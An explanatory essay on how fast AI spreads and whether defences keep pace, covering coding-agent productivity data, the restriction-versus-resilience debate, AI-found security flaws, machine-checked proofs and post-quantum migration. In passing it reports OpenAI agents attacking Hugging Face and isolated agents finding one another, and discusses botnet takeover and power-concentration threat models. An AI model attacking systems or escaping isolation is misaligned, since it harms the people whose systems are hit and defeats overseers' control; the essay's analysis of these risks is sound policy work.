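AI should spread fastest in software, since programmers need no new machines or maps. About 29% of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, were using AI coding agents by February 2026, according to a study cited in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 to find out what programmers gain from AI. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

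The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code with the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The effect was smaller at each later step towards a finished product.

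| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output after adopting all the tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the 30% rise in releases leaves out autonomous agents because they can't publish software directly. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 140% rise in commits, which is still much larger.

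Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the changes, test the product and decide to publish it. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the code that reaches each stage and the human effort there. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, output is

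*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort, and all three quantities start at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Programmers who want to double their output have to double the reviewing and testing too, or find a way to do without them.

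The final step is getting people to use the product. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and increased less on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four marketplaces in the study, and a growing share of new apps get hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. They also had no data on software companies write for internal use, where AI may be having a larger effect.

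This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it comes from the trade that has adopted AI most eagerly. Even there, access came almost at once and use followed within a few years, but the effect on what people receive has been modest. The AI Futures Project can answer that later agents may also do the reviewing and releasing, which would remove the bottleneck the formula describes.

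New releases and new users are sensible measures of benefit, but they can miss harm, because a programmer can affect many people without publishing a new app or winning a customer. For example, one of those extra commits may go into the program that runs ten million thermostats, and the next update will carry it to them.

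## Whether protection can spread as fast as the danger

People who agree about how fast AI is spreading can still disagree about whether the speed is dangerous. Fast spread is tolerable when defences, rules and repairs keep up, and people who fear it mostly doubt that these will. Suppose a faulty update turns off the heating in five million homes. If the maker notices the next morning and a second update fixes everything by evening, most families are cold for about a day. If a technician has to visit every home to fix the thermostat, some families will have no heating until spring.

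### Restricting AI or preparing for it

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing he has seen about AI. He describes their view that new technologies normally start a contest between attackers and defenders that settles into a new balance, as it did between computer viruses and antivirus software. He is much less confident that this will happen with AI, which he expects to become dangerous in one field after another, and he thinks governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

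Kapoor and Narayanan predict slow economic change because organisations take a long time to adapt. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that attackers can avoid this delay, because a criminal with a new tool does not have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Slow adoption therefore does not protect against misuse, and they rely instead on *resilience* to deal with it, meaning the capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt.

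Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restriction partly because they think restriction won't last. Governments have had some success in limiting nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, but AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. They estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best, so restriction can delay the spread of the best AI by only a few months. To delay it longer, governments would have to license models, restrict open-weight ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. The United States once tried something similar with encryption software, restricting its export and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

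Kapoor and Narayanan think that delaying a model's release to test it could give defenders useful time, if the testing is done well. But they would put most of the effort into defenses such as AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and power grids, rewards for reporting flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These help whether or not an attacker has used AI.

They also admit that governments have done little of this. A president can restrict a company with one order, whereas resilience needs legislators, agencies and thousands of local bodies to act together, and the American federal government is bad at coordinating them. Their argument makes a good case that resilience would be the better policy if governments carried it out. It gives much less reason to expect that they will, and hospitals stay exposed until they do, even if protecting them would be cheaper than licensing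 AI.

### What to do with extra time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for AI companies to slow, but not stop, the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a persistent *botnet* (a network of captured machines) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

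Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside each leading company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the whole job of building better AI.

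He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive or attack anyone effectively, and studying them for those dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He argues that slowing down to give that research an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

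Kapoor and Narayanan's few months and Amodei's year or two are compatible because they refer to different delays. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how long companies can keep an existing capability from the public, which depends on how soon somebody else builds or publishes a similar model. Amodei wants the leading companies to reach dangerous capabilities later, which depends on whether their rivals slow down too. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but President Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which is unlikely to help win China's agreement.

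### How far a few months go

A delay protects the public only if people use it to prepare. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, argue that society's defences depend on the time between a company telling its government about a dangerous capability and malicious people obtaining it. If the company keeps quiet for two months, everyone else loses two months of preparation. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which is much longer than Kapoor and Narayanan's gap.

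The value of a head start depends on the repair. Suppose, as before, that 15% of the ten million thermostats can't receive updates and that 10% of the rest install a new update each day. A software repair would reach almost all of the other 8.5 million within three months. If the repair needs a new chip, and owners replace 800,000 thermostats a year, a three-month head start would protect only 200,000 homes, or 2%, and a two-year head start would protect 16%.

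In April 2026 Anthropic gave software defenders a head start of this kind. Under Project Glasswing, it let more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, search their own code for flaws with a model it had not released to the public. According to IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026), the model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ed Skoudis, who runs a security-testing company, said defenders were always behind because the industry released flaws faster than it could fix them, and that this was a chance to get ahead. Nick Reese of New York University pointed out that a collection of unrepaired flaws would be a very attractive target for theft.

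Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies have the weakest defences. Those organisations also have to install the fixes that larger companies write, and the record on this is poor. WannaCry, like Slammer, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, about two months earlier in WannaCry's case. Rula and colleagues found plenty of software that was much further out of date. After a few months of warning, a large minority of machines would probably still be unprotected.

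### Wide access as a check on power

Slowing the spread of AI is also risky, because it can leave the best systems in very few hands. Clymer and colleagues want strict security for the most dangerous models, but accept that wider access might strengthen defences and make power less concentrated. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A state with a large enough lead might cripple its rivals' computers, and a government that ran its main functions on AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize total power. Opponents with comparable AI would have a better chance of resisting either.

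Protection can keep up with the danger only if defence is not much harder than attack. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in computing, where AI can speed up both. In biology, AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Threats of retaliation can deter governments but do little to stop the one person in ten million who wants to start an epidemic.

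Wide access also won't keep the leader in check if the leader pulls away faster than others can copy. From limited data, Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided no other bottleneck appears. A rival three months behind would then trail by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Getting a copy of the leader's model would not be enough for the rival to catch up, because the leader could run vastly more copies of it, as in Karnofsky's calculation.

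Consumer products give their owners little power to check the companies that control them. The owner of a thermostat, for example, can't use it to restrain the company that updates ten million of them. AI could be in every home in a country while a single organization kept the power to change it, so the number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how many could resist its misuse.

### Finding flaws and proving their absence

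Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about computer security because defenders have adopted very powerful tools before. A *fuzzer*, for example, tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs and finds flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers have been free for years, so attackers could use them too, but they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that security was worse on the early internet, when 15-year-olds brought down large shopping sites.

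Language models appear to find some bugs that fuzzers miss. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks one of its own rules. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code without the fix. The model found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code, while fuzzing with its help found none. Fuzzers are best at finding crashes, so the choice of bugs favoured the model. Still, if models can find bugs that older tools missed, it is hard to say that society has already absorbed this kind of tool.

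The experiment also shows how quickly models are improving. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models could recall some of the bugs from their training, but of the nine that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. Makers of closed commercial products keep an advantage over attackers because outsiders usually can't read their source code, whereas anyone can read the code of open-source software.

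The same method uncovered a new flaw in Caliptra, a *root of trust*, which is the part of a chip that checks a device's built-in software before running it. Digital signatures protect a device only if the code that checks them works, and this flaw could have let the chip run unverified software.

Finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. The 21-bug experiment turned up 316 other bugs by accident, of which 127 were apparently new to the people who maintain the software. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. An AI company with the best models and plenty of engineers can do that, but a rural clinic has to wait for its suppliers to fix the software it uses.

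Programmers can try to prove that software is free of a certain kind of flaw, instead of hunting for flaws one at a time. Experts have done this by hand, but it takes years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which other programs use as components. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Bugs in Software") explains that Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into exact mathematical statements about what the software should do, then proved them for 239 points where data can enter the libraries. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and write a proof for the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes, which ordinary tests had never included.

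Proofs of this sort could in principle have prevented the CrowdStrike failure, in which a program tried to read a value that did not exist. But so far they cover only fairly simple programs for one family of chips, running in a model of Linux, whereas CrowdStrike's program ran in the core of Windows. A proof also covers only the properties somebody thought to specify, and Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that people can't anticipate everything. For example, a proof that a thermostat's program never crashes would not rule out a bug that turns off the heating on 29 February.

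Even so, proofs suit rapid updates unusually well, because a computer can check a proof much faster than anyone can find it. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed sending a proof along with a program, so that the receiving machine could check it before running the program. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, devices could refuse any update that arrived without one, and the protection would spread as fast as the updates.

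### Replacing cryptography in old devices

Cryptography is a harder case. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They told the American government and restricted access to the findings. They see no immediate threat to the public. The newer *post-quantum* standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses. Both companies are working to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

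This is close to the best possible use of a head start, because the people who found the danger were not attackers, they reported it promptly, and a replacement already existed. The replacement still has to be installed everywhere, and that has historically been very slow. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the American standards institute, NIST. A strong new encryption method became standard in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES, the stopgap it replaced, until 2024. Researchers found in 2005 that SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures, was weaker than expected. NIST now recommends abandoning it completely by the end of 2030, 25 years later.

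Part of the move to post-quantum encryption has gone quickly. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reports that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already uses it, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Browsers and servers get frequent updates. But the National Security Agency warns that signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Owners may have to replace the whole device.

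An attacker who learns to forge the maker's signature can get past these checks, and the maker can no longer rely on the same channel to send a repair. So however fast updates spread, the new check has to be in place before anyone breaks the old one. No update can protect data that spies have already copied and are keeping until they can decrypt it.

The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the American government has brought forward its deadline for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030. Britain's cybersecurity centre advises large organisations to finish the move by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. If all ten million thermostats needed new chips, replacing them within four years would mean replacing 2.5 million a year, about three times the usual rate. People could do that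 if they were frightened enough to pay for it, but not in the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan expect restriction to gain.

### What it costs to limit one change

Makers and owners can also limit the harm from a single change without knowing in advance what will go wrong. The simplest way is to send updates in stages. If a carmaker sends an update to 300 cars first, it has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one car in a hundred, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that affects one car in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 cars for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. Waiting is also risky when the update repairs a security flaw, because the other cars stay exposed and criminals may find the flaw by comparing the old software with the new. A sensible maker might wait weeks before sending a new function to the remaining cars but only hours before sending an urgent repair. Urgent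 repairs are therefore the riskier kind of update, since there is less time to notice their faults.

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get. The National Security Agency advises isolating and monitoring systems that owners can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Owners lose some of the convenience of a connected system, and someone may have to visit each machine to update it. Separation is also easy to get wrong. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on memory sticks, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents still found one another.

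A buyer who uses several suppliers has to train staff on each product and track each one's flaws, and the suppliers may still share an AI model. Cryptographers have a better way to use variety. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends hybrid schemes, which combine several methods. If a device demands two signatures made by different methods, a forger has to break both. By contrast, if half of a country's locks are one brand and half are another, a burglar who can defeat either brand can open half the locks. The main drawback of hybrid schemes is size. By Barker and colleagues' figures, an older signature and a post-quantum one together take up about seven times as much space as the older one alone. That is trivial for a phone, but it may be too much for a cheap sensor.

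Manual fallback means keeping some way to work without the system, such as a keyhole in a smart lock or paper forms in a hospital. A burglar can pick the keyhole, though only one door at a time. The larger drawback is that staff forget how to use the paper forms unless they practise, and practice slows the hospital down on days when nothing is wrong. Fallback also can't save a driver whose car loses power in fast traffic. But it depends less than the other measures on guessing the cause of a failure, and even an AI system that adapts to every software repair can't jam a mechanical lock it has no way to reach.

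The company or hospital that takes these precautions pays for them, but much of the benefit goes to other people. A shopper comparing two smart locks can't see which maker tests its updates on a few homes first, so the careful maker may just look expensive. Governments can change this when they are the customer. The Free Press Journal reports that new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, so a supplier that hasn't prepared will lose the sale.
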